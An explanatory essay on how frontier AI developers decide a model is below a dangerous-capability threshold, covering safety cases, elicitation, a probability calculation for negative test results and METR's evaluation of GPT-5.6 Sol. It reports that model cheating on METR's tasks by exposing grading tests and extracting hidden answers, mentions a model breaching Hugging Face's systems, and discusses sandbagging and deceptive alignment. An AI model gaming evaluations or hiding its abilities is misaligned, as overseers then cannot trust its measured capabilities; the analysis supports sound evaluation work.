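# When an AI developer finds that a model is below a danger threshold: the safety claim behind the finding and who checks it

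## Capability thresholds and what follows on each side of the line

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which an AI developer says it will need stronger safeguards or a safety argument. Thresholds usually cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, test new models against these thresholds and formally record what they find. A finding that a model has not crossed a threshold is called a below-threshold determination. In most cases the company can then release the model with its ordinary protections.

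Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, in the spirit of a framework that the non-profit evaluator METR had introduced. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in December. Both policies came before any model had the dangerous abilities they covered, and this was partly intentional. OpenAI has since explained that it wanted a guide for spotting progress and for planning what to do once the abilities appeared. Cost was another reason. Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that safeguards should be proportional to risk, with the strictest protections on the most dangerous models and more freedom for the rest. It also hoped that other companies would copy the approach and that regulators would learn from it, and to a fair extent they did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organisation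 that studies AI governance, counts such frameworks among the foundations of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

Proportionality has a price. If heavy safeguards apply only to some models, a great deal depends on sorting the models correctly.

### Three thresholds in plain words

A model crosses Anthropic's 2025 threshold for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. The baseline is what those people could do with the online resources available in 2023, given funding and up to a year but no specialist knowledge at the start. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that this comparison is hard to make in practice.

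OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two alternative conditions for Critical, the company's highest threshold for cyberattack capability. A model meets the first if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It meets the second if, given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish. Anthropic had no cyber threshold in 2025. It did not yet know where to set one, so it listed cyber operations as a capability under "ongoing assessment".

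For automated AI research, Anthropic set the threshold at the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The worry is that AI could speed up AI development beyond people's ability to evaluate and manage the results. While models were well short of the threshold, the company allowed itself a simpler test. If a model could not handle a wide range of software tasks that take a skilled person two to eight hours, Anthropic would treat it as below the threshold.

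Each of these thresholds describes what somebody could do with the model, or what the model could do alone, and test scores are only evidence about that. Anthropic acted on this distinction in October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough below the threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests may miss new risks or signal danger too early.

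### The two routes to release

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force from May 2025 until February 2026, gives the clearest account of what happens on each side of a capability threshold. It grouped protective measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2, the baseline, consisted of a usage policy, training the model to refuse harmful requests, and security good enough to stop most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 required defences against persistent attempts at misuse, and strong protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against non-state attackers.

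Anthropic could release a model if it was far enough below the capability thresholds that ASL-2 safeguards were sufficient, or if it had passed a threshold and the ASL-3 safeguards were in place.

1. Preliminary assessment: is the model notably more capable than the last one that Anthropic tested in full?
   - No → no further testing.
   - Yes → step 2.
2. Comprehensive assessment: can staff show that the model is unlikely to reach a threshold?
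   - Yes → capability report → the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) decide → the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an outside body that Anthropic consults) receive the decision and the report → release under ASL-2.
   - No → step 3.
3. Anthropic acts as though the model has crossed → ASL-3 safeguards → safeguards report → the same two officers decide → the same two bodies receive the papers. In parallel, staff run a new capability assessment against the next threshold up → release under ASL-3.

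"Notably more capable" in the first step meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as raw computation, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. The six-month clause matters for models already on sale, because a finding that a model is below the threshold becomes less reliable as people learn to get more out of the same model.

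The second step had four requirements. Staff had to make a compelling case that they had mapped the most likely and most damaging ways someone could misuse the model, and had left out no substantial danger. They had to produce strong evidence from tests that the model lacked the necessary skills. They had to show that researchers with enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers could not get sufficiently useful results from it. They also had to make an informal forecast of whether more training or better technique would improve the results before the next round.

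Anthropic could move a model to the stricter route if staff could not make the case that it was below the threshold, even without evidence of danger. This is a precautionary designation, in which a developer treats a model as if it had crossed a threshold because crossing cannot be ruled out. Anthropic expected that the designation might last for a substantial period.

The stricter route also requires a finding of "below", but for the next threshold up. Anthropic could release a model under ASL-3 safeguards only if it had also confirmed that the model did not need ASL-4, a level whose contents the company had not yet written down. So every release under version 2.2 depended on a finding that either the model itself or the earlier model used for comparison in the preliminary assessment was below a threshold.

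OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. When OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025, its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, reviewed the test results and determined that both models were below the High threshold in every category.

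In early August 2026, OpenAI gave Astra, a much stronger model, a precautionary designation because it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then required monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools, and it kept a significant number of research workloads paused until they met a new security standard. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, after the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser in expert-led tests and chained them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. The company reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to trick it into cyber misuse, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI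 released the model on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

A working attack on a hardened browser shows directly that a model has a skill, but for o3 and o4-mini the panel had only results that fell short and a judgement about what that meant.

A model can also be above the threshold in one risk category and below it in another, since each finding concerns one threshold. For its November 2026 release, OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but rated only Astra High for self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Sol therefore has heavy safeguards in the first two categories but was found to be below the High threshold for self-improvement.

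### The documents and the tests behind them

In a capability report, a developer sets out its test results and concludes which thresholds a model has crossed. Anthropic's 2025 definition was narrower and covered only reports in which the company attested that a model was sufficiently far from each relevant threshold. The company committed to publishing a summary when it deployed the model.

A system card is a public document that describes a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, usually issued when the model is released. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes the evaluations behind each threshold decision and then, in a separate part, the safeguards. A system card is often the only account of a below-threshold finding that readers outside the company will see.

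A risk report assesses the risks of all of a developer's models together. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to producing one every three to six months. Each report must cover every publicly deployed model and some internal ones, estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The usual templates come from aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls the safety case "an aspirational north star" because AI developers cannot yet match the rigour of those industries. A safety case can rest on safeguards or on the claim that the system is not capable enough to cause the harm, which is called an inability argument.

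Elicitation is the prompting, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to test model versions without the safety training that might hide an ability and, at a minimum, to fine-tune them to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often.

Weak elicitation can produce a false negative, a finding that a model lacks a capability it has. So can narrow evaluation coverage, where the tests miss some of the routes by which a model could cause the harm. Testers cannot ask anyone to build a real weapon, so they use a proxy task, a safe and measurable stand-in that may be a poor guide to the real task. The model may also perform below its ability, which is known as sandbagging. Sandbagging is harder to dismiss when the model shows evaluation awareness, meaning it recognises or suspects that it is being tested.

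### The frameworks in late 2026

Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026. Version 3 keeps capability thresholds, with some new wording, but drops the fixed safety levels as a plan for future models and relies mainly on periodic risk reports. Anthropic still uses the old level names for protections already in place. For future models, it found lists of specific controls too rigid and now describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make. It also separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, reasoning that a company that pauses alone may leave the lead to less careful rivals. Between risk reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it deploys a model that, by its own assessment, is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public.

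When the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework appeared, AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities. Sixteen months later, the company had a model that might be at that level. By then it was rewriting the framework again, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August. The rewrite came after another of OpenAI's unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A separate governance framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, covers its legal duties in California and the EU.

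Google DeepMind has had a Frontier Safety Framework since 2024. Its thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels, and the company runs early-warning tests meant to flag a model before it reaches one. Under the 2025 versions, a model that reaches one needs a safety case before general release.

The three companies differ over what a developer must do once a model crosses a danger threshold. All of them still have to decide, for at least one threshold, that a model has not crossed it, which raises the questions of what supports that finding and who checks it.

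## Why "not crossed" is a safety claim

A developer that releases a model because it is below a threshold is reasoning that the model cannot do the dangerous thing and that ordinary protections are therefore enough. Researchers who study safety cases have worked out what must be true for the first claim to hold, and it takes much more than a low test score.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments for an AI system's safety into four kinds. The first is that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe. The second and third allow that it may be able to, but hold that outside controls would stop it or that it reliably behaves well. The fourth, for systems too complex for people to judge, is that a trustworthy AI adviser vouches for the system. The paper compares these with reasons to think someone won't steal a diamond: he is an infant, he is in jail, he doesn't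 steal, or the head of the security service says the diamond is safe.

The infant illustrates the inability argument, the one frontier developers have used most. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) observed that companies relied mainly on it to argue that their models could not cause catastrophic harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) agreed, and added that companies often left the argument implicit in their choice of threats and tests.

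### The premises of an inability argument

Clymer and colleagues broke the argument into six premises:

1. A red team (testers who play the attacker) has identified strategies by which users, or the AI system itself, could cause the harm if nothing restricted them.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a model that cannot do the tasks cannot carry out the strategies.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after testers fine-tune it to do them.
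4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has at those tasks.
5. The model will remain unable to do the tasks throughout its deployment, even as it learns or as people modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies, compared with the people and AI systems that might look for them.

Testers can directly observe only one of these premises, that the model fails the tasks. The others concern the quality of the tasks and the testers, and what will happen after release.

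The argument is that anyone who could do the dangerous thing could also do the proxy task, so a model that fails the proxy cannot do the dangerous thing. This works only if the ability to do the proxy is necessary for the harm; it isn't enough that the two usually go together. One of the paper's illustrative proxies is scoring above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapon development. A model that scores 45% has failed, but it might still answer the few questions on which a particular terrorist was stuck.

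Testing for a prerequisite can make this step safer. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) considers AI systems that might persuade a company's employees to weaken its safeguards. A developer could argue that a model consistently fails tests of manipulation, or that the model lacks an ability any such campaign would need, such as strategic planning.

In 2025, Google DeepMind built a full safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro around prerequisites for harm. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the company argued that a model secretly pursuing its own aims could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, meaning a grasp of its own circumstances. The company then used proxy tests to support the claim that Gemini lacked at least one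 of the two. The case would therefore still hold if the company were wrong about only one ability, but a flaw in the testing method might undermine it by affecting both findings. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which builds on Google DeepMind's case, lists as a weakness that two claims rest on the same kind of proxy test rather than on independent evaluations.

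A developer can show that a model has an ability by having it do the task, but showing that it lacks one is much harder, because a model that fails may do far better with a different prompt or may be deliberately underperforming. Clymer and colleagues therefore put most trust in supervised fine-tuning, in which testers train the model on worked examples by people who can do the task. If the model still fails after this training, that is strong evidence that it lacks the ability. They give less weight to a failure after reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, because it can't reward the right approach if the model never tries it. Whether either kind of training brings out everything a model can do is an open empirical question.

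Because a model might hold back, questions about its abilities are also tied to questions about its aims. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026), which takes a safety engineering approach, covers weapons capabilities and deceptive alignment in one case study. Deceptive alignment is when a model only appears to share its developer's goals. It makes sense to consider the two together, since a model that hides its aims could also hide its abilities.

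Developers can compensate for some of this doubt with a margin of safety. They can test easier versions of the dangerous task and find the hardest one the model can complete. Clymer and colleagues think an inability argument can be strong enough on its own, but only with a large margin, such as the one for GPT-2, an early and weak language model. They expect the argument to stop working for more capable systems, since one that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. An inability argument is therefore easiest to make for models that raise little concern, and gets harder as a model nears the threshold.

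### The same premises in a company's finding

The four requirements in Anthropic's 2025 policy closely match these premises. Threat mapping covers the strategies and the skill of the people who looked for them, and testing covers the proxy tasks and the model's failure at them. Elicitation covers the premise about fine-tuning, and forecasting covers the premise that the model will continue to lack the capability.

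Anthropic's finding also had to hold after release, barring surprising advances in widely accessible techniques for improving a finished model. The company included headroom in case someone stole the model or used its fine-tuning products to push the model over a threshold, though it conceded that such effects are very hard to estimate. If a model came out just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training until stronger safeguards were ready.

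The policy required an "affirmative case" in both the capability report and the safeguards report. So, as written, it required an argument for a finding that a model was below the threshold, just as it did for a set of safeguards.

The finding also depends on the premise that the risk from a model below the threshold is tolerable, which no capability test can establish. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) accept that a safety case could rest mainly on the argument that a system crosses none of the thresholds in the developer's policy. But the developer would then also have to justify the thresholds and explain why a system below them is safe enough to release in the chosen way. A pure inability argument concludes that a system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A finding that a model is below a threshold claims less. For example, a model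 below Anthropic's biological threshold can still give a novice some help, and Anthropic has to defend the view that this much help is tolerable.

### From a broad claim to a test score

Goemans and colleagues provide a template for writing out such an argument in full for cyberattacks, using a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. The writer starts with a broad claim, breaks it into narrower ones until each is specific enough to test, and attaches evidence to the narrowest claims. Each step down depends on a side-claim, usually that the breakdown is complete or that the test is a fair substitute for the real thing. The writer also lists defeaters, which are reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence.

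The table follows one branch of the template from top to bottom.

| Step | Claim | Side-claim it depends on | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of attack | The model poses no unacceptable risk through familiar kinds of cyberattack | The developer can catch and respond to new kinds of attack after release | New attacks do harm before anyone can respond |
| Scenario | The model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in attacks on critical infrastructure | The developer has chosen the right scenarios, including the easiest harmful ones | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
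| Proxy task | The model does not help a non-expert reach apprentice level on two sets of hacking puzzles, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them | The puzzles and pass marks reflect real attacks | Evaluators have an incentive to pick tasks the model does badly |
| Result | The model scored below the pass mark in an automated test with human oversight | Testers brought out as much ability as the scenario requires | A hostile state has better training data than the testers |

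The hacking puzzles are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. They are easy to grade, since a player either finds the string or doesn't. Setting the pass mark is harder because the developer needs to know how non-experts and apprentices perform without the model, and volunteers in a study may lack the time or motivation of a real attacker.

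The template gives no evidence for some side-claims, including the claim that weak elicitation and sandbagging are the only important ways a test could understate a model's ability. The paper acknowledges this and calls uncertainty about completeness perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases.

The first row is also complicated by kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, which a developer cannot test for. For these, the template relies on safeguards: monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the case, and a plan for taking the model offline. The template uses an inability argument because that is the simplest kind, but it still needs somebody to watch the model after release and be willing to withdraw it. The paper adds that developers have strong incentives against withdrawing a product.

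### Four verdicts and the burden of proof

After testing, a developer can reach one of four verdicts on a threshold.

| Verdict | What the developer is claiming | What it has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Not crossed | The model lacks the ability | That the ability is absent, usually with a margin |
| Cannot be ruled out | The evidence does not settle the matter | Nothing yet, but it has failed to prove absence |
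| Treated as crossed | It will act as if the model has the ability | That its safeguards are good enough |
| Crossed | The model has the ability | That its safeguards are good enough |

"Cannot be ruled out" describes the evidence, while "treated as crossed" is a decision about what to do. The two are easy to confuse because under Anthropic's 2025 policy the first led automatically to the second. A company with a different policy could admit that it cannot rule out a danger and still release the model with ordinary protections.

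The default matters most when the evidence is mixed. Buhl and colleagues explain that a safety case starts from the assumption that a system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. Anthropic's policy had the same default, so gaps in the evidence counted against release under baseline safeguards. If a policy instead presumed that a model was below the threshold until a test showed otherwise, gaps in the evidence would favour release, and weak testing would make a below-threshold finding more likely.

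The default can change which safeguards a model is released under, as Anthropic's two releases of May 2025 show. The company found Claude Sonnet 4 below its threshold for biological and similar weapons and released it under the baseline ASL-2 safeguards. It could not reach the same finding for the stronger Claude Opus 4, so it released that model under ASL-3.

Part of the evidence came from a trial that Anthropic describes in the system card for the two models. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25%, the group with Sonnet 4 42%, and the group with Opus 4 63%. Anthropic calculated that Sonnet 4 improved scores by a factor of 1.70 and Opus 4 by 2.53.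 It had judged beforehand that a factor of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would add significant risk.

So Opus 4 was below the company's own threshold, and every participant had also made critical errors. Anthropic nevertheless decided that 2.53 was too close to the threshold to rule the danger out. The size of the trial supports that caution, because it was too small to reliably distinguish 2.5 from 2.8. Each group's average had a margin of 11 to 13 percentage points. If both margins are taken at their extremes, the factor for Opus 4 could be anything from about 1.3 to 6.3, though both extremes at once are unlikely.

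Two long virology tasks gave more worrying results. Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling the dangerous ability out, a score above 80% as ruling it in, and anything in between as a reason for more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% on the first task and 72% on the second. A company that decided mechanically from a single result would have declared Opus 4 below the threshold based on the trial, but above it based on the first virology task. Several outside testers also told Anthropic that Opus 4's performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested.

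Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents the resulting safeguards as a precaution. The company had not determined that Opus 4 needed them, was still investigating, and might return to baseline protections if it found that the model did not. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not certain the model posed severe bioweapon risks but had not ruled out the possibility. To remove the safeguards, Anthropic would have had to establish that Opus 4 did not need them, which it had failed to do in May.

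The test results were only part of the reason for the decision. After its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to be prepared and to start improving the protections through use. With the safeguards ready, the company could much more easily leave the question open. A developer without them would have had to either delay the release or find that the model was below the threshold, which gives it a strong reason to be satisfied with the evidence.

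The finding for Sonnet 4 was also a judgement call. Its scores on the virology tasks, 55% and 64%, did not meet Anthropic's own criterion for ruling the ability out. The trial had used an earlier version of the model that was probably less capable. Anthropic relied on the evidence as a whole, including the view of Deloitte's experts that Sonnet 4 performed much like Sonnet 3.7 and clearly below Opus 4. It planned more analysis but did not expect the result to change. The finding may well have been right, but it was a claim that a danger was absent, made on incomplete evidence, and the model's release under baseline safeguards depended on it.

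### How much a negative result proves

A short calculation shows why the premises matter so much. The numbers are invented, but the method is the standard one for medical tests.

Suppose that, before testing, there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. If it does, the tests have an 80% chance of covering the route by which it could cause harm, and when they do, testers have a 70% chance of getting the model to show the capability. The tests then catch a dangerous model 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.7). Suppose they also wrongly flag a harmless model 5% of the time.

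Of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the capability, and the tests would catch 112 of them and miss 88. Of the 800 that lack it, the tests would wrongly flag 40 and clear 760. Of the 848 negative results, 88, or about 10%, would belong to dangerous models. A negative result therefore only halves the original 20% chance that a model is dangerous.

If the tests caught the capability 95% of the time, they would miss only 10 of the 200 dangerous models. There would be 770 negative results, and about 1.3% of them would be wrong. The general formula is

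P(capable | negative) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

where p is the chance that the model has the capability before testing, d is the chance that the tests catch it if it is there, and f is the false alarm rate. The table adds two cases in which one part of the testing is perfect, and a column for a model that is as likely as not to have the capability.

| Chance that the tests catch the capability | Chance it is present after a negative result, from 20% before | From 50% before |
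|---|---|---|
| 56% (coverage 80%, elicitation 70%) | 10% | 32% |
| 70% (perfect coverage) | 7% | 24% |
| 80% (perfect elicitation) | 5% | 17% |
| 95% (both about 97.5%) | 1.3% | 5% |

Perfecting one part of the testing can't make up for gaps in another. If a model has a 20% chance of being over the threshold before testing, and the tests have 80% coverage, a negative result still leaves at least about a 5% chance, however skilled the elicitation. The chance before testing also rises as models improve, so the same negative result is much less reassuring for a model near the threshold than for one far below it.

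A second round of testing would lower the 10% to about 5%, but only if its mistakes were independent of those in the first. If both rounds missed the same route to harm, or used the same inadequate prompts, the figure would barely fall. So it matters whether two claims in a safety case rest on the same kind of test.

Nobody can yet fill in this formula with reliable numbers. Balesni and colleagues, who also break the risk down into probabilities, expect that estimates made with current methods would be badly calibrated. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative standard of acceptable risk for a similar reason, but they still recommend that future safety cases attach a probability to each claim, because readers can't tell how confident a developer is when it only labels a claim "true". To give even rough numbers, a company would have to say whether it thinks its tests would catch a dangerous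 model half the time or nearly always.

If there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, the chance of catastrophe is lower, because somebody would still have to obtain the model's help, try to cause the harm and succeed. But a developer that wants to rely on such people being rare also has to argue that they are rare. The acceptable levels of risk in this literature are very low. In a sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues set the limit at a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more.

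### Whether the finding only sorts models

A developer could object that a threshold finding only identifies which models need extra work. On this view, "not crossed" means that a model does not need that work, without implying that it is safe.

A company that reports "not crossed" has not said that its model is safe in every respect. The finding covers only the dangers for which the company has set thresholds, and a model below all of them can still do harm in other ways. The finding is also compatible with some increase in risk, and it assumes that the baseline safeguards stay in place.

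Classifying a model as below a capability threshold is also a safety claim because of how the threshold is defined. Anthropic defined a capability threshold as a level of ability that signals a meaningful increase in risk if the model stays under its existing safeguards. A developer that finds a model below that level is therefore saying that the existing safeguards are still adequate for that danger.

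Under the policy, any model below the threshold is safe enough, but this justifies releasing a particular model only if the developer finds that the model is below the threshold. The finding is therefore a safety claim too, although the developer might argue that it merely reports where the model falls and that the safety claim belongs to the policy. If the finding is wrong, the company releases a dangerous model with protections that it has itself called inadequate for such a model. Balesni and colleagues include this kind of error among their examples of unacceptable outcomes. In their example, a model with very dangerous hacking abilities underperforms in its tests, and its developer rates it as medium risk.

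A mistake about a model's abilities does more damage when the developer has found the model to be below the threshold than when it treats the model as dangerous. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* notes that many of the defeaters it lists would be fatal to an argument based only on the model's inability, but are less serious in a case that also relies on control measures and other safeguards. A model found to be below the threshold has only its baseline safeguards, and Anthropic assumed in its own testing rules that attackers might get around these. This doesn't settle how much documentation the claim needs, and a full safety case for every minor model would be expensive.

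## Whether the tests bring out what the model can do

A developer that finds a model below a threshold is also claiming that its tests brought out what the model can do, because poor testing and a real lack of ability produce the same low score. Recent measurements suggest that scores can depend heavily on how testers try to draw out a model's abilities.

### Why failure proves less than success

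If a model completes a task once without cheating, it can do the task. Failures only limit how often it could succeed. Suppose testers run a task ten times and the model fails every time. If its true success rate is q, the chance of ten straight failures is (1 − q)^10. That chance drops to 5% when

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

If a model fails a task in all ten independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers need about 30 straight failures to bring the upper limit below 10%, and about 300 to bring it down to 1%.

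Even if a model fails 300 times, we can rule out only bad luck. If the prompt was clumsy or the model lacked a tool, we still know little about how it would do with a better prompt or the right tool.

### How much each method moves a score

The most useful measurements come from hacking puzzles and software tasks, which a computer can grade.

Rewriting the prompt costs little and can improve a model's performance a lot. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested how much an attacker with less than $36 of computing time and no outside help could improve an open coding model at hacking. They used 36 puzzles from a competition for high-school students, of which the model solved 58% on a single attempt with the standard set-up. In the best method, the model read the record of each failed attempt and rewrote the task instructions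 before trying again. This raised the success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 80%. Part of the gain came from having more than one attempt, but rewriting the prompt worked better than repeating the same one. The model was fairly small and is now old, so frontier models may gain more or less.

Tools and scaffolding can matter as much. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it run commands, see the results and plan its next step. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a comparison on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 fixed 33% with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found in 2024 that elicitation made a much bigger difference than model version on some tasks. A developer that clears a new model by comparing it with an older one could therefore miss a real advance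 if it tests the new model with a weaker set-up. Good scaffolds also take time to build. In its research on time horizons, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and did less for the others, and it treats the results as lower bounds.

Extra attempts help most when the attacker can tell whether an attempt has worked. This is usually true of hacking, since an intruder knows when he has got in. Wei and colleagues raised the number of attempts from one to ten on three sets of hacking puzzles and found significant gains, though each additional attempt tended to add less. But a real login page may lock the account after a few failures, which stops the attacker from simply trying again. Developers have not settled on how many attempts to allow in tests. Wei and colleagues note that OpenAI counted success within 12 attempts for o3 and o4-mini, while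 Anthropic allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet 30 attempts.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect of letting models resubmit answers on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Scores rose by 6 to 17 percentage points, with the largest rise on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. On that benchmark, resubmission added about 9 points without feedback and 25 when the model learned whether each answer was right.

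The same researchers, at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, also studied the computing budget. Testers usually set this budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The table compares the budgets that published tests normally allow with the much larger ones in the study.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
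|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are averages with a spread of 10 to 11 points either way, so they are a poor guide to any one model. A developer also cannot predict from the subject alone whether a bigger budget will help. A medical benchmark with a tiny budget gained almost nothing.

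Cybersecurity is the part of the study closest to a danger threshold. AISI gave ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at 71 hacking puzzles. All ten were still improving when the budget ran out, so none of their scores was a ceiling, although a gain of one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens was enough to count as improving. In a longer simulated attack on a network, with a budget of 100 million tokens, three of five models were still improving. Of the two that had levelled off, the oldest had apparently reached the limit of its ability, while the newest, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the 32 steps.

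McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually score higher at large budgets, where they solve harder tasks and do so more reliably. As models approach the danger thresholds, a test with a fixed budget can therefore underestimate what each new generation can do by more than it did for the one before.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Wei and colleagues trained their model only on 33 of its own successful attempts, and it then did better on puzzles it had not seen. Longer training raised its success on a single attempt at the practice puzzles, but also made its answers less varied, so repeated attempts helped less. Because the methods interact, a developer can't estimate the most a model can do by adding up the gain from each.

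A model that knows an answer may still refuse to give it. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, tested four older models on chemistry questions that were relevant to weapons but harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70% to 75% correctly. The researchers then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests. GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Accuracy and compliance are different measures, so the gap between them doesn't show how much removing refusals would raise a model's score. But a tester who made only the dangerous requests would have learned mostly about o1's willingness to help rather than its knowledge of chemistry. This is why developers may need to test a version of the model that has been trained not to refuse, as Anthropic's 2025 policy required.

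### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

Testers can do all of this and still not get a usable score. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably without the usual guardrails), and access to the raw reasoning the model writes before answering. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up its coding software and answered METR's questions about risk.

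METR set out to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time. Task length is judged by how long a skilled person would need. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured time horizon therefore depended on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

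| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

When a model copies a hidden answer, evaluators don't learn whether it could have worked the answer out. METR regarded none of the three ways of scoring such attempts as a robust measurement. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting them as failures makes sense for ranking models, since a cheat deserves no credit, but it is not cautious when the aim is to rule out a danger, because it treats an ability the model did not show as one it lacks. Counting them as successes may overstate what the model can do, because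 exploiting a flaw in a test may take quite different skills from doing the task.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement and would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Together these suggested that the model was not much more capable than other models of its time.

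In terms of the earlier formula, the time horizon test barely changed the probability that the model was dangerous, so the conclusion rested largely on what METR had reason to believe without it. That can be enough when a model is far below the threshold. The judgement was probably right, and it is consistent with OpenAI's later decision to rate a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, High rather than Critical in the same category. But the trend is least helpful for a model that departs from it, and that is the kind of model it is most important for a threshold test to catch.

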